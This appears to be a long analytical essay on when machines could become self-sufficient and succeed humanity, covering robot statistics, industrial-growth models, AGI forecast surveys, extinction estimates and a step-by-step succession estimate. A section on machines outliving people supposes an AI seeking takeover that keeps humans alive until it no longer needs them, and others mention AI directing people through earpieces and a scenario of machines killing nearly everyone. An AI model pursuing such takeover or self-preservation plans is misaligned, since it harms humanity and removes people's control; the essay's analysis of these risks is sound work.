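Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). That was 9% more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years earlier. China accounted for 59% of new installations in 2025. The federation expects yearly installations to rise from just over 600,000 to 806,000 in 2029, which is steady growth, far from explosive.

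Most of these robots are arms that repeat one job in one place. Taking over a mechanic's varied work would require a far more adaptable machine, and humanoid robots are the best-known attempt to build one. Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) reports that companies sold only about 7,000 of them for industrial and professional use in 2025. Many went to researchers or to companies that wanted data for training AI. Carmakers were testing at most tens of them per plant. Bank of America nonetheless forecasts shipments of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, which would mean shipments doubling about every 13 months.

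Two company reports from November 2025 give some idea of how dexterous and reliable robots are. Figure, an American manufacturer, wrote that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant during an eleven-month trial. The robots ran for about 1,250 hours, less than one full-time worker would work in that time, and their forearms failed more often than any other part. Physical Intelligence, a robotics start-up, reported that letting robots learn from their own practice had roughly halved their failures on some difficult tasks, and that one robot had made espresso for 13 hours. Both companies had an interest in reporting good results. In a 2025 contest of 50 simulated household chores, the winning program scored only about 26%, including credit for partly finished work.

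The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that most humanoids in use do specialised jobs and often need a person to steer them remotely. It lists robust handling of objects, maintenance costs and safety standards among the unsolved problems. Picking up something fragile without crushing it is harder for a machine than running or boxing, which humanoids can do in public.

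A robot also needs a very low error rate to work alone. Suppose it performs one action a minute for eight hours and needs a person's help after any failure. With a 99% success rate per action, its chance of finishing the shift unaided is 0.99^480, or less than 1%. At 99.99%, the chance is about 95%. Lee recalls that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations about ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long the rest would take.

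Cotra and Lee disagree about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mainly their brains, in which case better AI would make existing bodies much more useful. Lee emphasizes hands, batteries and repair costs. He grants that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned other machines with bigger knobs.

### The case for fast growth

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, describe three stages of rapid growth in machines that build machines. AI first directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the robots and their factories double about once a year. Finally, microscopic machines copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things do. The last stage relies on technology that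 nobody has, but the second requires only physical equipment like today's and AI good enough to run it.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed calculation for that second stage. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, starts with US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce today because a country gains little from building factories it has no workers to staff. If robots did all the work, factories could build their own workers and the economy could reinvest nearly everything it produced.

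Von Neumann also devised the mathematics for this. In a balanced economy where every industry grows at the same pace,

growth rate = (new equipment made in a year / equipment already in use) − share that wears out

and the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, the longer version of Binder's calculation, gives a central growth rate of 0.788 a year for factories that run as intensively as they would in a national emergency. The doubling time is then 0.693/0.788 years, or about ten and a half months. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as expected and factories ran only as hard as they do now, the economy would still double in just over two years.

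These figures assume no new technology. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* lets the machines choose cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and production methods from any period since 1947, and estimates four to eight months.

Binder expects a slower start, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and few machine tools for making more. He estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Investors would bid up the price of machinery, and factories might even hire more people for a while. But a robot that cost $30,000 and replaced labour worth $30 an hour around the clock would earn back its price in six weeks.

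### What could slow it down

Binder's electricity estimate looks optimistic compared with past growth. World electricity generation took about 25 years to double to its present level. China doubled its own in about seven years during the 2000s, with a huge construction workforce and a government that wanted the power stations. Robots could work day and night, but to meet the estimate they would have to nearly halve China's time, the fastest for any large build-out so far, while there were still few of them.

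Raw materials matter less than one might expect. Mining is about 1% of American output, and *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* finds that poorer metal ores would reduce the growth rate by about 0.02. Oil is a bigger problem, because building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. If the machines used solar panels, batteries and nuclear power instead of fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years at today's costs.

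Construction delays and permits also become more costly as growth speeds up. In an economy that doubles every ten months, an investor whose money is tied up for two years in an unfinished factory misses more than two doublings. American power projects completed in recent years typically took about five years from applying for a grid connection to starting up. Binder replies that places with strict rules would lose business to permissive ones, and that some government would say yes. That seems likely for one factory, but a chip industry that spans a dozen countries needs approval from many governments.

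Wear could stop the robot population from growing. Suppose each robot contributes enough work in a year to make 0.8 of another robot, together with the chips, power and factory space it needs. If robots last ten years, a tenth of them wear out annually, so the population grows at a rate of 0.7 per year and doubles in about a year. If they last only one year, the population shrinks at a rate of 0.2 per year. Binder's six-week payback also depends on durability, because a $5,000 repair every week would cancel almost everything his robot earned. He argues that robot hardware is good enough, since remotely operated machines have handled radioactive material since the 1940s and now perform surgery. Those machines show that a skilled controller can make up for clumsy hardware, but they have technicians to maintain them.

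Tacit skill, the know-how that people have never written down, may be harder to replace than physical labor. Lee thinks that if all the chip industry's employees vanished but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could need decades to restart it. Something similar happened on a small scale when the United States tried to resume making Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads. Few of the original staff or records remained, and the new batches did not work properly. Scientists eventually discovered that the old process had depended on an impurity that its makers had not known was important.

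Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this kind of know-how because it is profitable, and that more intelligent AI should rediscover whatever is missing by reading and experimenting. The Fogbank story partly supports her, since the scientists did recover the process. But they had the support of a functioning country and only had to work out how to make one material. Machines on their own might have to solve thousands of such problems before the spare parts ran out.

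Chips may be the weakest point in Binder's calculation. One commenter suspected that advanced chipmaking would be too complex to double every year. Binder answered that chips are a small share of all equipment, so the economy could build extra capacity to make up for long waits. But he conceded that he had not examined the industry in detail and that a broader category might hide a shortage. Lacking even a small share of the equipment can stop the rest of production, as a lack of vitamins would in the lunar factory.

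His reply about jobs that robots can't do has a similar gap. He writes that if people still had to do one task in twenty, freed workers could concentrate on those tasks and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. He may well be right about growth, but an economy twenty times the size of ours would still fail Cotra's test if it needed people for those tasks, so fast growth is not evidence of self-sufficiency.

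### From 5 million robots to 5 billion

Five billion robots would be more than one for every human worker. Going from 5 million to 5 billion is a 1,000-fold increase, or about ten doublings (2^10 is 1,024), so the time required depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Doubling time | Where the pace comes from | Time to 5 billion | Date if growth at this pace starts in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Binder's fully automated economy | 10 years | 2045 |
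| 2 years | the same economy without fossil fuels | 20 years | 2055 |
| 5 years | a slower build-out | 50 years | 2085 |
| 8 years | the 9% growth of 2025 | 80 years | 2115 |

If human-level AI arrived in 2035 and set off the growth, the dates for a robot workforce in the four rows would be up to 70 years apart. Forecasters who agree on when human-level AI will arrive could therefore disagree by decades about when machines could do without people.

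Machines might need fewer than 5 billion robots. A robot that never slept could work more than four times as many hours as a person, and a civilisation of machines wouldn't need restaurants or schools. If 50 million robots were enough, getting there from the 90,000 humanoids that Bank of America expects in 2026 would take about nine doublings, which would still take decades at the slower rates. Starting from the 5 million robots already in factories would take only three or four doublings, but most of those robots can't leave their workstations.

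The build-out could also begin before human-level AI, which would bring the dates closer together. Cotra expects companies to automate the AI supply chain as the technology improves, and doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary skills. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population is possible within five years of January 2026 and more likely than not within ten. She also allows for a stranger alternative to robots, in which a superintelligence directs laboratory work to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

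In Asterisk, Lee puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. He once visited a company whose delivery robots already worked well on pavements and seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. He thinks that even a perfect humanoid prototype would need another 10 to 20 years to become hundreds of millions of affordable machines. Both forecasts are personal judgements, and they differ largely because the forecasters disagree about how far intelligence will overcome physical obstacles.

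Machines could succeed humanity before they can run without people. Lee thinks AI could in theory run a society of people who wore cameras and earpieces and did as they were told, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He doubts that people would put up with it, and a general strike could shut the machines down.

### Machines that outlive us and then fail

Machines could also displace humanity before they could manage without it. Killing people is much easier than replacing them, since a war or an engineered disease could do it in months. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* maintains that computers unable to replicate can never threaten humanity's existence, unless they accidentally start a nuclear explosion that kills everyone. Such an accident could happen before machines were able to run without people.

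Power would probably fail first. Gas and coal plants would run out of fuel, and nuclear reactors would shut down when the grid became unstable. Dams and solar farms could last longer, so a prudent AI might move to a few data centres near them and rely on spare parts.

A computing system running without people would gradually lose chips. While training its Llama 3 model in 2024, Meta recorded roughly 200 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory in 54 days, on a system of 16,384 chips. That is equivalent to about 8% of the chips a year, though some needed only a restart. If 8% of the remaining chips failed permanently each year and were not replaced, half would be gone in a little over eight years and 99% in about 55. Running the chips gently and keeping spares in storage would slow the loss, but the system would still eventually need a way to make new ones.

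An AI that planned ahead and wanted to survive would have a strong reason to keep people alive until it could do their work. Planned Obsolescence argues that an AI that killed everyone too early would destroy itself too, so one seeking to take over might first try to become less dependent on people, and people could watch for signs of that. This protects humanity somewhat, but only against machines that care about their own future and judge it correctly. An AI pursuing a short-term goal might not care whether it survived. One that did care could still misjudge its readiness, because people fix small problems that no record mentions.

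Even machines that passed Cotra's test could fail later. They might lose a rare skill and discover decades afterwards that they needed it, or redesign themselves so often that they damaged something essential. Human societies have lost skills too, but their members could always farm and have children without the chip factories that machines would depend on.

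## Forecasts, from a few years to several centuries

Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when machines could do without people, and few others have put a date on that. Most published forecasts are about human-level AI. Some are about full automation of labour, when machines could do every job, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people. Fewer are about superintelligence, and hardly anyone has given a date for machine succession.

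The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers the latest round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 but did not publish until September 2026.

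The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) draws on answers that a standing panel gave in April and May 2026. The panel's experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at AI companies, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting competitions, answer the same questions.

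The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts a narrower event, the "automated coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) gives the dates that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland chose early in 2026. The group moved its dates slightly closer again in August.

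Sutton's odds come from the BetaKit article *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means something close to human-level AI.

| Kind of event | Date made | Exact event | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coding | early 2026 | An AI company would rather lose its programmers than its AI | 50% by mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) | AI Productivity |
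| Human-level AI | 1988 | A $10,000 computer performs like a human | about 2028 | Hans Moravec |
| Human-level AI | 1999 | A computer passes for human in conversation | 2029 | Ray Kurzweil |
| Human-level AI | 2018 | AGI | 50% by 2200 | Rodney Brooks |
| Human-level AI | 2022 | AI passes three of five tests | not by the end of 2029 | Gary Marcus |
| Human-level AI | March 2024 | AI matches human intelligence | at least ten years, probably much longer | Yann LeCun |
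| Human-level AI | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 | AI Impacts, in Portfolio |
| Human-level AI | 2025 or earlier | Something resembling AGI | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 | Sutton, in BetaKit |
| Human-level AI | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 80% before 2100 and, if so, 50% by 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
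| Human-level AI | July 2026 | One system passes four tests, including a robotic one | 50% by October 2032 | Metaculus |
| Full automation | 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | by 1985 | Herbert Simon |
| Full automation | October 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | Grace and colleagues |
| Full automation | December 2024 | Every occupation is automatable | 50% by 2098 | AI Impacts, in Portfolio |
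| Superintelligence | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine exists | more likely than not by 2000 | I. J. Good |
| Superintelligence | 1993 | People have the means to create superhuman intelligence | by 2023 | Vernor Vinge |
| Superintelligence | 2005 | One year's new machine intelligence is a billion times all human intelligence in 2005 | 2045 | Ray Kurzweil |
| Superintelligence | October 2023 | AI is vastly better than people in all professions | 10% within 2 years of human-level AI, 60% within 30 | Grace and colleagues |
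| Machine dominance | 2015 | Inorganic intelligence overtakes or transcends humans | perhaps in one or two more centuries | Martin Rees |

Only Rees has an entry for machine dominance, and he qualified it with "may". Vinge expected the human era to end "shortly after" superhuman intelligence arrived, but he didn't give a year for that end. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario with an ending in which machines kill nearly everyone around 2030. The scenario describes what could happen but doesn't assign a probability to it. Sutton thinks succession is inevitable, but he gives odds only for AGI.

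The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. On the same condition, experts gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by their 80% chance that AGI arrives this century gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with 50% reached in about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two questions, and the median expert may be a different person for each.

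### Why the dates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of AGI. The panel defines it as a system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times their cost. Metaculus requires a machine to pass a two-hour conversation test, answer exam questions, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car, all of which it could do without being good at a profession such as law.

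Forecasts are earlier still under a looser definition. In October 2026 Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought it already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. The sample was small, and about 6% thought superintelligence already existed, so some of the researchers were evidently using the terms loosely.

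Forecasts also depend on how much physical work the definition of full automation includes. Computerworld's *AI pros are increasingly uneasy about the technology* includes two outside experts' views on full automation. Chris McComb of Carnegie Mellon University called it extremely unlikely by 2037, because AI struggles in unfamiliar situations and the world is full of them. Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute also doubted the 2037 date, but thought machines could do the vast majority of present jobs by 2050. He imagined a parcel travelling from a house in India to a cabin on a remote American lake without anybody packing, driving, flying or delivering it. Machines would have to do all of that physical work, however awkward the location, whereas a definition limited to office work would only require them to book the delivery.

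Forecasters also use different methods, and some extend a trend. METR, for example, measures how long software tasks would take a skilled person and finds the longest ones that AI can complete 80% of the time. When the Forecasting Research Institute's survey began, the longest such task took a person 1.5 hours. Reaching 8 hours would take about 2.4 doublings, so someone who expected a doubling every year would predict late 2028. The survey's median expert predicted 2030, or one doubling about every 21 months. Extending the trend gives a definite date, but only for software tasks that somebody can score, and the trend may not continue.

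Others take an outside view, which means setting aside the details and asking how often similar efforts have succeeded. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives one version. If an effort has failed for T years, the chance that it also fails for the next n years is

(T + 1) / (T + n + 1)

AI research began in earnest in 1956, so T is 70. The rule then gives a 1 − 71/95, or about 25%, chance of human-level AI by 2050, and about 51% by 2100. It would have given the same answer if AI in 2026 had been no better than in 1960, which seems a serious weakness. It is still a useful check on enthusiasm because it starts from the fact that many people have expected success before.

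LeCun, Marcus and Brooks have more specific doubts. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models lack an understanding of the physical world and cannot plan well enough to reach human level. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks systems that learn statistical patterns will stay unreliable unless engineers combine them with explicit reasoning. Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues that when people see a machine do one thing well, they wrongly assume it has the general competence a person would need to do the same thing. He also expects even working inventions to spread slowly.

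These doubts do not all imply late dates. LeCun objects to one method, and a new method could remove his objection. Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on his forecast, with five tests for AI: understanding a film, understanding a novel, writing 10,000 lines of reliable code, putting mathematical proofs into formal notation and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. AI would need to pass only three, so Marcus could lose such a bet even if AI failed the cooking test.

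### If AI does the research

Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development generally give earlier dates. Suppose human-level AI needs another 20 years of research at today's pace. If research gets 10% faster every year, that work takes about 11 years, or about seven if it gets 30% faster every year.

AI was already doing a good deal of AI research by the end of 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in November. That does not make research 5.7 times as fast, since agents can produce a lot of code without finding anything out, and experiments still have to wait for chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) takes seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years, because the work is mostly digital and often has clear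 measures of success, and AI companies have plenty of data about how they do it. It also notes that AI that does well on benchmarks sometimes fails to speed up real projects.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers whether this kind of feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years, and the median answer was about an even chance. But they gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people in all professions two years after human-level AI, and a 60% chance after thirty years. Most of them therefore allowed for a long interval between human-level AI and superintelligence. A forecaster who expects rapid feedback would shorten that interval to months, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* shows why that forecaster might no longer consider the feedback hypothetical.

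### What one change of wording can do

In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers about almost the same achievement in two ways: when unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. In both cases it told them to consider what was feasible, even if nobody used it, and to ignore jobs where being human matters in itself, such as jury service.

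The combined answers gave a 50% chance of automating all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. The 69-year gap makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation too. Different groups of researchers answered the two questions, so no individual had to reconcile the two dates.

Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap between the answers to the tasks question and the occupations question. Before the occupations question, respondents were asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and were asked to name one of the last jobs that machines would master. Thinking about a surgeon's manual work may have made full automation seem harder. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The gap was still 56 years in the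 latest survey, so it was not limited to one year.

Forecasts also depend on whether researchers are asked for a date or a probability. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) re-examined individual replies about automating every task. Researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 20 years, but others asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30%.

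Combining the replies requires further choices. Half the people who gave dates for full automation put a 50% chance of it within 70 years, but a few gave such large numbers that the mean was 784,000 years. AI Impacts avoids this by averaging the probabilities for each year rather than the dates. Adamczewski prefers the median, with some hesitation, and merges the questions about tasks and occupations. His version gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

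The researchers disagreed widely. For 2048, a quarter of them gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. News reports have mostly cited the earlier date for tasks, which is the most dramatic part of a survey that also contained much more cautious answers.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Simon's machines could not do all human work by 1985, and Good's ultraintelligent machine did not appear by 2000. Simon had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Vinge's thirty-year forecast period ended in 2023, though he said he would be surprised only if the event came after 2030. Moravec's date has not arrived, but computers reached his estimate of the necessary processing power well before they could do what a person does.

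More recent forecasters have also been too early. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* cites Musk's late-2024 prediction that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. At the end of 2026, the best agents still needed human help with many tasks that take a few hours. Dario Amodei's forecast of systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027 has a year left.

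In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whichever decade that was, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. A date about 20 years away is convenient for a forecaster because it is close enough to interest an audience and far enough away that few people will remember to check it.

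However, famous wrong predictions give a somewhat unfair picture. When Donald Michie questioned 67 computer scientists in 1972, nearly all thought human-level AI would take at least twenty years. Counting errors is also biased, because until human-level AI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be shown to be wrong. If Brooks's forecast of 2200 is a century and a half too late, nobody can know that yet.

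Smaller milestones allow a fairer test, because forecasts of them can prove either too early or too late. In 2016, researchers told AI Impacts that AI would write a good high-school essay in about 2026, but chatbots could do so by the end of 2022. The researchers also expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, which proved too early. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI achieved it in July 2025.

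Something similar happened while the Institute's panel was answering in 2026. The median expert expected the METR record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an Anthropic model with a score of 3.1 hours. Forecasters have lately expected digital skills to arrive later than they did, and some physical skills to arrive sooner. Any estimate of when machines will become self-sufficient has to allow for both errors.

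Forecasters also revise their dates in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* follows named individuals, since a survey's average can change just because different people answered it. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. FutureSearch links the second change to rapid progress at Anthropic. Forecasters who move their dates by a year or two after each batch of news may be honest, but the exact year deserves little confidence.

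Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, revised his forecast by more. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as having once expected AI in "decades or centuries" and now thinking it might take only a few years. Rees wrote in 2015 that that year's smartphones would have seemed magic twenty years earlier. Rees's own forecast spans a range wide enough to allow for most surprises of that kind, but the width also makes it hard to use.

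### Estimates of catastrophe

People also estimate the chance that AI will end in disaster, which is not the same as the chance of machine succession. AI Impacts asks researchers for the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the latest survey, where the mean was 18%. About a quarter of researchers gave at least 25%.

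These figures do not reflect a consensus. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the 2023 answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk also asked 241 language models the same question. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied much less. The models were probably trained on published surveys, so their agreement adds very little evidence.

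Estimates from forecasting tournaments are lower. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the result of the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament as about a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction this century. That was the specialists' median, and the superforecasters' was about 0.4%. The tournament's question covered only extinction by a fixed date, whereas AI Impacts' general question also covered disempowerment and set no date.

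Several AI researchers gave much higher personal estimates in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton thinks 10% is not unreasonable but says nobody knows how to estimate it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes an estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, who named no date, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these estimates would be a mistake because they differ in time frame and assumptions.

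Critics doubt that such questions can produce useful answers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven regrets taking part in the AI Impacts survey because it did not specify how extinction would happen or what the AI could do. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies that it is worth knowing whether researchers are worried. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that it must be possible to disprove a scientific claim.

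Khlaaf is right that one event cannot prove a 10% estimate wrong. We can still score the same forecasters on many smaller questions, but the Institute found in 2025 that accuracy on near-term questions had no clear connection with people's estimates of long-term risk, so both sides include good short-term forecasters. The surveys show fairly reliably what researchers fear, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely it is to happen.

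Extinction and succession can each happen without the other, so even a perfect estimate of the chance of catastrophe would not measure the chance of succession. A deadly plague that terrorists had designed with AI would count under the AI Impacts question, even if no machines outlasted the victims. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 38% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey saw malicious use by people as the main danger of the next ten years.

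Someone who welcomed a peaceful handover to machines might not call it severe disempowerment, and so would leave it out of their estimate of catastrophe. An invented example shows how far the chance of succession could differ from the chance of catastrophe. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%, including a 4% chance of a catastrophe that no machine civilisation survives. If succession could happen only through catastrophe, its chance would be 6%. If there were also a 15% chance of a peaceful handover, it would be 21%.

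Forecasts that define catastrophe more loosely are even weaker evidence about whether machines will succeed humanity. A panel of 272 experts, organised by MIT researchers, judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Losses of over $100 billion counted as catastrophic, and a bad cyberattack could cause those without giving machines any authority.

*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This warning comes closer to succession because it concerns who is in control, but Christiano puts no number on the risk.

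### One estimate, step by step

Since nobody has surveyed experts about machine succession, any estimate has to combine separate judgements. A simple version is

chance of succession by year Y = chance of human-level AI by (Y − lag) × chance that control passes

The lag is the time between human-level AI and machines that can run without people. The last factor is the chance that such machines have the final say by year Y, given that they exist.

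For human-level AI, the middle case uses the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, adjusted for the chance that it never arrives this century. Interpolating between them gives a chance of about 22% by 2040 and 69% by 2080. The middle lag is 20 years, roughly the time needed to build billions of robots if their number doubled every two years. The middle chance that control passes to machines is 30%, a figure invented for this report because no survey estimate exists.

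The estimated chance by 2100 is therefore 69% × 30%, or about 21%. The table changes one input at a time. The early case, for somebody who thinks Metaculus is about right, assumes an 80% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and 90% by 2080. The late case uses the 2023 survey's answers about full automation, which imply 12% by 2040 and 32% by 2080.

| What changes | Succession by 2060 | Succession by 2100 |
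|---|---|---|
| Nothing (middle case) | 7% | 21% |
| Human-level AI comes early | 24% | 27% |
| Human-level AI comes late | 3% | 10% |
| Lag of 10 years | 12% | 22% |
| Lag of 50 years | 0% | 12% |
| 10% chance that control passes | 2% | 7% |
| 90% chance that control passes | 20% | 62% |

The estimate for 2060 depends slightly more on the date of human-level AI than on anything else, and a long lag rules out succession by then. The estimate for 2100 depends most on the chance that control passes. Changing that chance from 10% to 90% moves the estimate by 55 percentage points, compared with 17 for the date and 10 for the lag. The range for control is wide because people disagree that much. Sutton would choose a figure near 100%, while someone who expects people to keep AI as a tool might go below 10%.

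The calculation treats its inputs as independent, which they may not be. If human-level AI arrives soon, people will have had less time to learn to control it. Suppose the early and late cases are equally likely, and the chance that control passes to machines is 50% in the early case and 10% in the late one. The chance of succession by 2100 is then 24%. Multiplying the average chance of human-level AI by 2100 (61%) by the average chance that control passes (30%) would give only 18%.

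Machines might also gain control before they were self-sufficient, by directing human workers as Lee imagines, in which case the zero in the table would be too low. A ban or a war could instead lower the figures. The estimates are therefore not predictions, but the effect of the time span does not depend on the exact numbers. If human-level AI had arrived by 2100, even a fifty-year lag would make little difference by 2215, the end of Rees's two centuries. His forecast would then depend almost entirely on whether people kept control, and he gives no probability for that.

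## A few centuries against billions of years

A fifty-year delay hardly affects a forecast for 2215, and it matters even less to Rees, who compares the whole dispute about dates with the time the Sun has left. The dispute looks trivial by comparison. Whether that supports his conclusion depends on how much time there is and on what we can infer from a very long time.

### A calendar of the universe

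The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised picturing such lengths of time by compressing the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang into one calendar year, with the present at midnight on 31 December. A day represents about 38 million years, and a second about 437 years. The table continues into the following year at the same scale.

| Event | Distance from the present | Date on the calendar |
|---|---|---|
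| Earth forms | 4.5 billion years ago | early September |
| Life begins | about 4 billion years ago | mid-September |
| Our species appears | about 300,000 years ago | 11 minutes before midnight on 31 December |
| Farming begins | about 12,000 years ago | 27 seconds before midnight |
| Engineers build electronic digital computers | about 80 years ago | a fifth of a second before midnight |
| Rees's two centuries run out | about 190 years ahead | less than half a second after midnight |
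| Land plants die out | 1.35 to 1.87 billion years ahead | 5 to 19 February |
| The Sun uses up the hydrogen in its core | 5.4 billion years ahead | late May |
| The Sun swells and engulfs Earth | 7.6 billion years ahead | about 20 July |
| New stars all but stop forming | 56 billion to 10 trillion years ahead | 4 to 725 years later |

Rees says in *Deep Time And The Far Future* that the Sun has six billion years of fuel left, but he puts it at around five billion in a lecture he adapted for the WorldPost. The model in the table, from Schröder and Smith's *Distant future of the Sun and Earth revisited* (2008), gives a figure between the two. Schröder and Smith also expect the Sun to go on swelling for another two billion years after that, until it is 256 times as wide as it is now.

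Estimates of how long stars will keep forming vary far more. Adams and Laughlin, in *A Dying Universe*, expect the gas that forms new stars to run out after one to ten trillion years, and the smallest stars to burn for more than ten trillion. *Relative Likelihood for Life as a Function of Cosmic Time* (2016) assumes that galaxies will receive little fresh gas, and predicts that star formation will fall below a hundred-thousandth of its present rate in 56 billion years. The future also looks smaller if we count stars instead of years. *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation* (2024) estimates that about 32% of all the stellar mass that will ever form has already formed.

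### How long Earth stays habitable

Biological humans who stay on Earth have much less time left than the Sun. As hydrogen fuses, the Sun's core becomes denser and burns faster, so the Sun brightens by about 1% every 110 million years.

Rock weathering may slow the resulting warming. Carbon dioxide dissolves in rain and reacts with silicate rock, and rivers wash the products into the sea, where they end up as carbonate on the seabed. Volcanoes later return the gas to the air. Warmth speeds up the reaction, so a hotter Earth should have less carbon dioxide in its atmosphere and a weaker greenhouse effect. But plants need carbon dioxide and will starve if weathering removes most of it. If weathering removes less, they will eventually overheat.

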